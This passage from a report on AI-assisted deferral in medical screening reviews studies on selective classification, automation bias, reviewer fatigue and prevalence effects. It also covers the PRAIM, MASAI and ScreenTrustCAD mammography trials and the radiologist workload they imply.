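Smaller shifts can still make a threshold unsuitable. When Konuk and colleagues moved their systems to new hospitals and ultrasound machines, the best results required more help from doctors. They warn that a threshold chosen on the original data may not carry over. Leibig and colleagues' thresholds carried over quite well. Their model correctly cleared 60.7% of exams at the sites that had supplied its training data and 63.0% at the two new ones. But all eight sites belonged to the same national programme, and the tests covered the same three makes of machine. A hospital that differs more from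 the development sites should set its threshold on local cases, as the CoDoC researchers did at the American community centre.

### Unequal effects on patient groups

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays where the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Doctors often treat pleural effusion with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients matter most because their condition may be undiagnosed.

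A threshold doesn't catch these errors if the model makes them confidently. Suppose the model is right on 60 of 100 such patients. A higher threshold defers 25 of the patients the model had right and 10 of those it had wrong. The model is then right on 35 of the remaining 65, so its accuracy for this group falls from 60% to 54%.

Average accuracy on the X-rays rose as the model abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-off group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst-off group's accuracy fell steadily. Even where every group improved, those with high accuracy tended to gain more. Jones and colleagues largely prevented this by training the model to be about equally accurate for all groups before it abstained at all. This method requires the developer to know which groups to protect and to have them labelled in the training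 data.

Later tests on mammograms are more encouraging. In the British data, CoDoC's diagnostic model raised more false alarms than radiologists did among women over 70. CoDoC recovered much of the lost accuracy by deferring more of these women's cases to radiologists, although it did not know the women's ages. Leibig and colleagues found that their model alone was less sensitive than radiologists in several groups of patients, but decision referral caused no significant loss of sensitivity in any of them. In their final test, sensitivity rose by 4.9 percentage points for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue and by 2.5 points for invasive cancers.

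Both studies checked groups that a hospital would think to check, such as those defined by age, breast density or tumour size. Someone would think to check a group like "fluid but no chest tube" only after suspecting that the model is using a shortcut. A hospital can look for such groups by reviewing the model's most confident errors on old cases and asking what the patients have in common.

Unequal deferral also makes some patients more dependent on reviewers having time. Older women in the British replay got better results because radiologists read more of their exams. If a hospital narrowed the deferral band to deal with a backlog, these women would probably lose more human readings than younger women would, and the model performs worst on their exams.

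## Experiments on how people handle the cases sent to them

Unlike the clinicians whose past decisions are used in replays, a reviewer in a working deferral system knows that the model abstained, may see what it would have predicted, and no longer gets most of the easy cases. If any of these differences changes the reviewer's accuracy, the replays and the threshold formulas use the wrong error rate.

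### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 online participants 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each one contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80, but the participants didn't know that. Each photograph came with one of four messages. (The last two accuracies in the table follow from averages in the paper.)

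| What the participant saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The notice alone helped. Bondi and colleagues did not time the answers, but they suspect that people concentrated harder once they knew a picture was difficult.

Seeing the model's guess made participants less accurate overall. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, and a wrong guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points while a right one raised it by only 5.1. This happened because people and the model struggle with the same photographs. About 70% of answers already agreed with the model before participants saw its guess when it was right, which left few answers to correct, but only 45% agreed when it was wrong, which left more correct answers to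 overturn.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that these exact effects would carry over to other tasks or to experts, and an experiment with clinicians found a different pattern. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American hospital clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause the condition, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half saw all of the model's predictions, while the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and they also withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect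 filter.

The results below cover only the diagnoses on which the model was unreliable.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Unreliable predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Unreliable predictions withheld, with a notice | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra overtreatment but did not reduce the extra undertreatment. Clinicians gave 69 out of 100 needed treatments when there was no AI and 58 when the AI had deferred.

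Some clinicians may have read the model's deferral as a negative result, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it wasn't one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diagnoses the model did show came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees "heart failure: likely" next to a deferral on pneumonia might treat the heart failure and forget the antibiotics. This second explanation applies only when a model answers part of a case and defers the rest, so the problem may be smaller for mammograms, which a model either decides or defers as a whole.

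The cases without AI always came first, so order could explain some of the change. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, but by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore prevent much of the rise, but the clinicians who had used such software also included more physicians and were older, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

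Total errors rose from 38% to 45%, a difference that chance could explain, and a rise of that size would change a threshold only modestly. If a notice raised the running example's 4% reviewer error rate in the same proportion, to about 4.7%, the cut-off for deferring would move from 5% to 5.7%. The shift towards missed disease is more worrying, because a missed disease usually does far more harm than an unneeded treatment, and a replay cannot detect the shift.

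### Showing the model's guess

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when there is good evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

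| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A product that was wrong on 30% of ordinary mammograms would not stay on the market long, but an error rate of 30% or more is quite believable on deferred cases. The Serengeti model, for example, was right on 98% of the photographs it kept and only 58% of those it deferred.

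*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then read the same ones six weeks later with the software's marks, which gives a cleaner measure than comparing different readers or cases. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second in these images.

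On 14 healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked as suspicious, however, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The marks did slow the readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds when there were no marks and 34 seconds when there were four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

Less experienced readers may be more vulnerable to false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

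AI suggestions can still help on average. The Radiological Society of North America reported an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. That test covered the full range of cases, including many on which the AI was confident and correct. A deferral system removes those cases and leaves the reviewer with the ones where the AI's suggestions are least worth following and people are most easily swayed. In the Serengeti experiment, showing the model's guess moved about 12% of answers towards it when people were unsure and under 5% when they were confident. The safest default is to hide the guess on a deferred case, at least until the reviewer has recorded an answer.

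### Guided deferral

A reviewer who sees only the model's guess has no way to judge whether it is any good. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, propose sending an explanation too, an approach they call guided deferral. Their language model classifies whether radiologists' reports of spinal MRI scans describe any of three kinds of narrowing at each of six levels of the spine. When its prediction is uncertain, it sends the case to a person with its best argument for the diagnosis, its best argument against, a conclusion and a probability.

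*Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example. The argument for the diagnosis was that the report described a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve root at the lowest level of the spine. The argument against it was that the report never named the condition. The model gave the diagnosis a probability of 60%. A reader could check both arguments against the report in a few seconds.

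In 2023 Banerjee, Teso and Passerini argued that deferral systems give decision-makers too little support and are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They proposed that the model offer guidance on every case while people make all the decisions. Strong and colleagues reply that this leaves people with all the work that deferral was meant to save.

The pilot study of guided deferral guarded against anchoring by having participants answer each question before seeing the model's guidance. Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, answered 30 of 540 questions, chosen because the model had been least certain about them. They saw the guidance only when their answer differed from the model's, and could then change it. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed an answer depended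 on whether the model was right, so they weren't just accepting its answers automatically.

This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about guidance shown before the first answer, which a busy department would probably prefer. The study also had no group that was told only that the model disagreed. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, which a one-line message could prompt just as well. Participants saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model, so nothing alerted them when both made the same mistake. The wildlife experiment suggests that shared mistakes are common on deferred cases. A test with radiologists that compared guidance before the first answer, guidance after it and a plain notice of disagreement would settle most of these questions.

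### A changed mix of cases

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, a tendency known as the prevalence effect. In one explanation, the multiple-decision model, people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target, but their ability to tell a diseased image from a healthy one stays the same. A list with more disease should therefore lead to fewer missed cancers and more false alarms.

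Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested this with 758 old Swedish mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the exams, two to each, and discussed any that either reader had flagged. They did not know how many cancers to expect. Six weeks later they read the exams again with AI marks.

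| | Cancers recalled, out of 379 | Healthy women recalled, out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 |
| Half-cancer list, no AI | 307 | 124 |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 284 | 53 |

Sensitivity rose from 61% to 81% and specificity fell from 98% to 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how much cancer there was and unintentionally lowered their threshold for recall. Part of the gap must have other causes, because different radiologists had done the original screening and had access to biopsy histories and any symptoms the women reported. The study radiologists had neither, nor any earlier mammograms, and they knew that no woman would be called back because of their answers.

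After seeing the output of the AI, which the researchers had set up for ordinary screening, the radiologists reversed 168 flags in their individual reads. A third of these reversals were on women with cancer. Nearly all of the reversals were on exams that the radiologist had rated in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion. Automation bias was again strongest where people were unsure.

Removing easy normal exams would change the mix far less than this experiment did. In the Californian data that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, ruling out three quarters of the exams would have raised the share with cancer from 0.8% to about 2.2% among those remaining. If reviewers still reacted as strongly as the Swedish radiologists, then in 1,000 of the remaining exams, 22 of them with cancer, they would find about 18 cancers instead of 13 and recall more than 320 healthy women instead of about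 20. No programme could cope with that many recalls, and such a strong reaction is unlikely when only about 2% of exams show cancer. Even a small part of that reaction would matter, though, because each extra recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time.

The experiment also doesn't account for how deferral changes the difficulty of the cases a reviewer sees. Its cancers were selected at random, so many were easy to see. A system with two thresholds decides both the obvious cancers and the obvious normals itself, and sends the reviewer the subtle cases. The reviewer might then find a smaller share of the cancers on their list, even if they have become more willing to recall patients. A gate-keeper clears only normal exams, so the obvious cancers stay on the list. Measured sensitivity could therefore rise under one design and fall under the other, and a hospital shouldn't use a reviewer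 error rate from one to set thresholds for the other.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers to become less sensitive if a programme still has them read the exams that software classifies as low-risk, because they will almost never see a cancer. The human read would then be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

### Time on task

The idea that attention fades during a long search goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In a laboratory test, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers spend two hours watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It led to rules on breaks for airport baggage screeners and people who read cervical smears. Radiologists seem to show it too, at least in experiments. *Retrospective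 Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six reading studies, each with 8 to 22 participants and no more than 100 cases.

Evidence from clinical practice looks different. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 English screening centres. Two people read every mammogram, in batches of about 35. In half of the batches, both read in the same order, and in the other half, the second reader read in reverse order. If attention fades during a batch, reversing the order should help, because the two readers would be tired when reading different women's mammograms and one could catch what the other missed.

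Reversing the order made no difference. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women with reversed order and 0.87% without, and recall rates and disagreements between readers were also nearly identical. An individual reader was as likely to detect cancer on the 40th mammogram as on the first, but recalled fewer women as the batch went on, from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% at the 40th. An earlier study of seven readers, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

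A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for attention to fade. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore combined batches that the same reader had done with less than 20 minutes between them. They followed readers through as many as 200 mammograms in a row, often more than two hours of work, and counted a cancer as missed if it appeared within three years of screening.

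| Position since the last break | Recall rate | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.7% | 74 seconds |
| 100th mammogram | 3.7% | 61 seconds |
| 200th mammogram | 3.2% | 55 seconds |

(These recall rates allow for the women's ages and screening history, so they are not directly comparable with those from the trial.)

Readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no statistically significant drop in cancer detection. Breaks partly undid the improvement, and the longer the break, the more women a reader recalled on returning. The researchers conclude that programmes should let readers work for as long as they like and choose their own breaks.

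In the only comparable study, of 148 Norwegian radiologists, cancer detection did fall over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 per 1,000 women (5%), while false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000. About 50 healthy women avoided a recall for each additional cancer missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries raised their threshold for recall as they went on. The English readers may have started with such a low threshold that raising it made them miss almost no additional cancers.

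The two results may be closer than they look, because the English model's margin of error includes the Norwegian figure. The model's best estimate works out to about 4% fewer cancers found per 100 mammograms, with a margin of error from 11% fewer to 2% more. That range rules out anything as steep as the fatigue curves in the simulations described earlier, at least for screening mammograms.

Several differences could explain why the laboratory results are so much worse. A radar blip disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader is finished with it. Screening readers also set their own pace, can stop when tired, and know that a miss could harm someone. Pace may matter most for a deferral system, because a growing backlog puts pressure on reviewers to work faster. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, vigilance held up fairly well at low and medium workloads but declined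 when bags came quickly.

### Reviewer accuracy as the deferral rate rises

None of these experiments varied the deferral rate, so nobody has measured how reviewers' performance changes with it, which is what a designer would most like to know. The evidence does suggest whether performance rises or falls over several parts of the range.

Raising the deferral rate makes the average deferred case easier, because the model defers its least confident cases first. People tend to do worse on the cases that models get wrong. In the Serengeti experiment, participants who had not seen the model's guess were right on 66% of the photographs that the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. A reviewer's average accuracy on deferred cases should therefore improve as more cases are deferred, if nothing else changes. To decide whether to defer slightly more cases, a designer needs the reviewer's error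 rate on cases close to the current threshold, which the average over all deferred cases will usually overstate.

Fatigue probably matters less than the simulations assume if the reviewers are experts who control their own pace and the session resembles ordinary screening. A designer can reasonably plan on no large loss of sensitivity over 200 cases in such a session. A session of deferred cases would be harder. Almost all of the mammograms in the English data were normal and many were easy, and no study here followed readers through 200 hard ones. The higher threshold for recall late in a session could also do more harm with deferred cases, because subtle cancers are the first that a stricter reader would fail to recall.

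The largest gap in the evidence is how a backlog affects speed and accuracy, which the queue calculations left out. No one knows whether a radiologist with 23 cases waiting reads as carefully as one with two. The English readers sped up by a quarter over a long session without obvious harm, but they worked at their own pace and had no queue of urgent patients.

A hospital can measure its own reviewers' error rates at different workloads. Airports routinely insert images of fake weapons among real bags to check whether screeners notice them. A radiology department could do something similar by adding old cases with known outcomes to the deferred list, on both quiet and busy days, and removing them before anyone contacts a patient. The test cases take up reviewer time, and staff should know that the department uses them. The hospital can then use the measured error rates in the formula for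 the threshold.

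## Trials and programme studies in breast screening

A study in a working screening programme can call back women whom only the AI flagged and find out whether they have cancer, which a replay of stored records cannot do. Three large studies have done this, one in Germany and two in Sweden. Together they included more than 620,000 women.

### Double reading and consensus

In programmes that use double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In Germany, if either reader finds it suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist decide at a consensus conference whether to recall the woman for more tests. Swedish programmes hold a similar conference with two radiologists, who need not be the original readers. In Britain, a third expert or a panel arbitrates when the two readers disagree.

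At the 12 German sites that Eisemann and colleagues studied, for every 1,000 women screened there were about 2,000 initial reads, 118 consensus conferences, 42 recalls, 10 biopsies and 6 cancer diagnoses. AI that saves initial reads can add work at the later stages, where each case takes much longer. Double reading could also be more accurate, since the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, according to figures quoted in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

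### PRAIM

The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. It put into practice the decision-referral idea that Leibig and colleagues had tested on stored exams, except that two radiologists still read every exam. The software, Vara MG, tagged exams as "normal" if it scored them as very unlikely to show cancer. For highly suspicious exams, the radiologist first read the exam without help. If they called it normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and they could then change or keep their decision. The software gave no opinion on all other exams.

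Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. An exam counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer, and for 59% of the women in that group only one did.

This freedom is the study's main weakness, because the normal tag was visible in the worklist and influenced which viewer radiologists chose. Some radiologists read the tagged exams in the AI viewer, which had a separate tab for reading them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy exams, with 59.4% tagged normal against 53.3% in the control group.

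Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to exams that, given the readers and the tag, were about equally likely to be in either group. The table shows the adjusted results. Its last column shows a hypothetical scenario in which nobody reads the tagged exams.

| Per 1,000 women | Control group | AI group | AI group with tagged exams unread |
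|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conferences | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Cancers detected | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI, with a margin of error from 5.7% to 30.8%. The differences in recalls and consensus conferences could be due to chance. Much of the gain depends on the adjustment, since the raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the margin of error ran from 10% fewer cancers to 12% more, so they could have missed a moderate bias.

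The safety net provides evidence that doesn't depend on the weighting. The software scored 3,959 exams in the AI group as highly suspicious. Radiologists had already flagged many of these, so they saw an alert on only 2,233. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. This amounts to one cancer for every 11 alerts shown and about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. It is also unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. The researchers plan to check those women's later diagnoses.

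More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the women, so counting every extra detection as a benefit would overstate the gain.

#### If nobody read the tagged exams

Radiologists in the AI group sent 8,032 tagged exams to consensus, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about six for untagged exams. If the tagged exams had gone unread, the group would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers. The safety net added far more than that, so detection in the scenario stays above the control group's.

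At two reads per exam and 39 seconds per read, readers spent an average of about 170 hours on the tagged exams for each cancer found in them. The exams closest to the threshold are more likely to contain cancer, so leaving those unread would save much less time per cancer missed.

The scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did in the study. About 1.6% of those exams showed cancer, compared with 0.6% of all exams, and this higher prevalence might make radiologists recall more women (the prevalence effect). The scenario also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because PRAIM has not yet reported on cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

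The tag may have affected the readers too. Readers found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. Those in the AI group may have read tagged exams less carefully, but they sent a slightly larger share of them to consensus than the control group did, which is evidence against this. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in the two groups combined, or to which exams radiologists chose to open in which viewer.

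#### From exams to reading time

The earlier estimate that tagged exams take up about 46% of reading time comes from PRAIM. For 1,000 exams in the AI group, one reader's time works out as follows:

- 594 exams tagged normal × 39 seconds = 6.4 hours
- 406 other exams × 67 seconds = 7.6 hours

Leaving the tagged exams unread would remove 59% of the exams but only 6.4 of the 14 hours of reading, because readers went through them faster. The median times show a similar gap, at 16 seconds for tagged exams and 30 for exams on which the software gave no opinion, so a few interrupted readings don't explain the difference.

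The 46% saving in reading time applies to a programme whose radiologists already see the tag. If the tag made them faster, a programme with no AI would save more by leaving these exams unread. If the exams took 50 seconds each without a tag, they would account for 52% of the reading time, and if they took as long as the others, they would account for 59%. PRAIM provides no better estimate, because the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

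### MASAI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their own exams. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

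The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. Exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

About 90% of exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For 1,000 women, that means 900 single reads plus two reads for each of the other 100 exams, or 1,100 reads instead of the 2,000 needed if every exam were read twice. This would be a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured.

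*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an early analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. In the full trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

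The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that screening missed and cancers that were not yet detectable.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
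| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Chance could easily explain the difference of 11 cases, which newspapers and universities reported as 12% fewer interval cancers. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count up to 20% more as "no worse", so the trial narrowly met its goal.

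The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it partly reflects how the trial calculated sensitivity. The trial divided the number of cancers found by screening by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. The result rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including slow-growing ones that would never have caused symptoms. Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers than standard reading, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had as many interval cancers as the standard-reading group (93), its sensitivity would still have been about 78.5%.

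The next screening round may have caught the other extra cancers anyway, in which case women gained earlier treatment, or these cancers may have needed no treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A harmless, slow-growing cancer could also have these features, so results from the next round would be more informative.

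MASAI gives a hospital considering deferral evidence that one radiologist with AI support can replace two on most exams. At least one radiologist read every exam, so the model's coverage was zero. The trial therefore does not show how many cancers a programme would miss if nobody read the exams with the lowest scores. It also changed the number of readers and the marks on the images at the same time, so its results can't separate their effects. The researchers acknowledged another limit, that all of the mammography machines came from one manufacturer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

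Denmark's programme reported similar gains without randomisation. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, the reading workload fell by about a third and recalls fell by about a fifth, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Recalls did not fall in MASAI, so a programme can't assume that fewer initial reads will mean less work later.

### AI as one of the two readers

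If AI replaces one of the two human readers, people do half as many initial reads, whatever threshold the programme chooses. The threshold determines how many exams the AI flags, and therefore how many exams people have to discuss.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the program Insight MMG each read exams from 55,581 women without seeing the others' answers. If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it. Because every exam had all three reads, the researchers could work out what would have happened with other combinations of readers.

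| Initial readers | Exams sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

At a Stockholm hospital, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased consensus discussions by 21% but reduced recalls by 4%, so the discussions filtered out the additional false alarms. For 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 reads and add 1,562 discussions. In the simulations reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues, arbitration rose by 270% or more. Part of the gap probably arises because the simulations counted only disagreements between readers, whereas the hospital discussed every flagged exam, including those that both radiologists had flagged, so its baseline was much higher.

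The filter may have been too strict. The AI alone flagged 1,898 exams (the last row of the table minus the first). The consensus radiologists recalled 87 of these women, fewer than 5%, but recalled 40% of the women flagged by at least one radiologist. Yet 22% of the 87 had cancer, compared with 15% of the women recalled from the other group. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists leaned towards dismissing an exam when they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong with it. If so, some of the 1,811 women they did not recall may have had cancer. The planned 23-month follow-up should reveal some of these cases.

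This also affects the estimate for one radiologist plus AI. In a programme that worked that way, the people in the discussion would know that only one colleague had cleared the exam. They might then recall more women, so the reduction in recalls could be smaller than estimated.

In the "AI alone" row, the AI effectively clears 94% of exams and defers the other 6% to people. It would have found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. Despite the similar cancer totals, the AI missed 23 cancers that a radiologist flagged and caught 19 that both radiologists missed. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing unread exams, but radiologists did read every exam, and the consensus radiologists could see the images' AI scores and that colleagues had already looked at them.

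British evaluations differ on how AI would affect workload. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) used stored exams from several screening programmes and concluded that AI as an independent second reader could greatly reduce the human workload while maintaining the standard of care. Shama Puri and colleagues, who tested an algorithm in Derby and Burton, were much more cautious. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader for breast cancer screening exams* reports that the algorithm flagged so many exams that British assessment clinics could not have coped if it had made recall decisions alone. Having people check its flags would instead have significantly increased consensus and arbitration work.

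Puri and colleagues think the algorithm flagged too many exams because, unlike a radiologist, it didn't compare each one with the woman's earlier mammograms. That may not be the whole explanation. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian test of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which access to earlier exams made no significant difference to a commercial model's accuracy. Even if a product considers earlier images, a programme should therefore check how many of its own exams the product flags before using it as a second reader.

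### How much radiologist time a saved read is worth

The Norwegian time estimate by Hovda and colleagues can be used to compare the time saved on reads with the time added by discussions and recalls. They collected staffing figures from all 16 of Norway's breast centres and reading times from 15. They allowed the minute per read and the hour per recall mentioned earlier, plus five minutes for a consensus discussion with an average of 2.5 radiologists, or 12.5 minutes of radiologist time. The average read took 41 seconds after they removed readings longer than ten minutes, so the minute per read leaves room for work outside the recorded time.

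In 2024, radiologists spent 6.5 person-years on initial reading, 2.9 on consensus and about 6.2 on assessing recalled women. Initial reading was therefore only about 42% of their screening work, and screening was 22% of their total work.

On these allowances, replacing one reader saves one minute per woman. That saving disappears if consensus discussions rise by 8 percentage points, from 7.2% of women to 15.2%, or if recalls rise by about 1.7 points, from 3.2% to 4.9%. If a reading takes the measured 41 seconds rather than a full minute, a recall rate of about 4.3% would cancel the saving. A programme should watch recalls more closely than consensus discussions, because one extra recall takes nearly as much time as five discussions.

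Applied to ScreenTrustCAD, the same allowances give a favourable result. For 100,000 women:

- 100,000 fewer reads save 1,667 hours
- 1,562 more consensus discussions cost 325 hours
- 131 fewer recalls save 131 hours

The net saving is about 1,470 hours, or 88% of the hours saved on reading. Without the reduction in recalls, it would still be about 1,340 hours. These estimates are rough because they combine Swedish case numbers with Norwegian time allowances, but the extra discussions would have to take several times longer than Hovda and colleagues assumed to cancel the saving.

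PRAIM's unread scenario would save time on reading, consensus conferences and recalls. Two readers take about 13 hours to read the exams tagged as normal. The scenario also has 22 fewer consensus conferences and about six fewer recalls per 1,000 women than the control group, which would save about another ten hours on the Norwegian allowances. Counting only reads would therefore understate the saving from leaving normal exams unread, but it would overstate the saving from replacing a reader if recalls rise.

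Hovda and colleagues treat one human reader per exam as the minimum. They cite current European guidelines and understand the EU's AI Act to require people to oversee AI decisions in health care. They add that oversight under the Act still needs to be defined, and that the Act might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

### How the studies chose their thresholds

Each study began with a different target, and none used the cost-based rules described earlier.

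| Study | How the researchers set the threshold | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Tag 60% of exams as normal and give alerts on 1.5% | 56.7% tagged, 1.5% eligible for an alert |
| MASAI | Give two readers to exams in the top band of a ten-point scale | About 10% of exams read twice |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Find 2% more cancers than two radiologists | 4% more cancers found |

PRAIM set its targets as shares of exams, which fixed the workload in advance and left the error rate to depend on how well the model ranked the cases. The actual shares came close to the targets across 12 sites and five makes of machine. The company updated its AI models three times during the study, so PRAIM was more a test of a policy of tagging roughly 60% of exams than of one model and cut-off.

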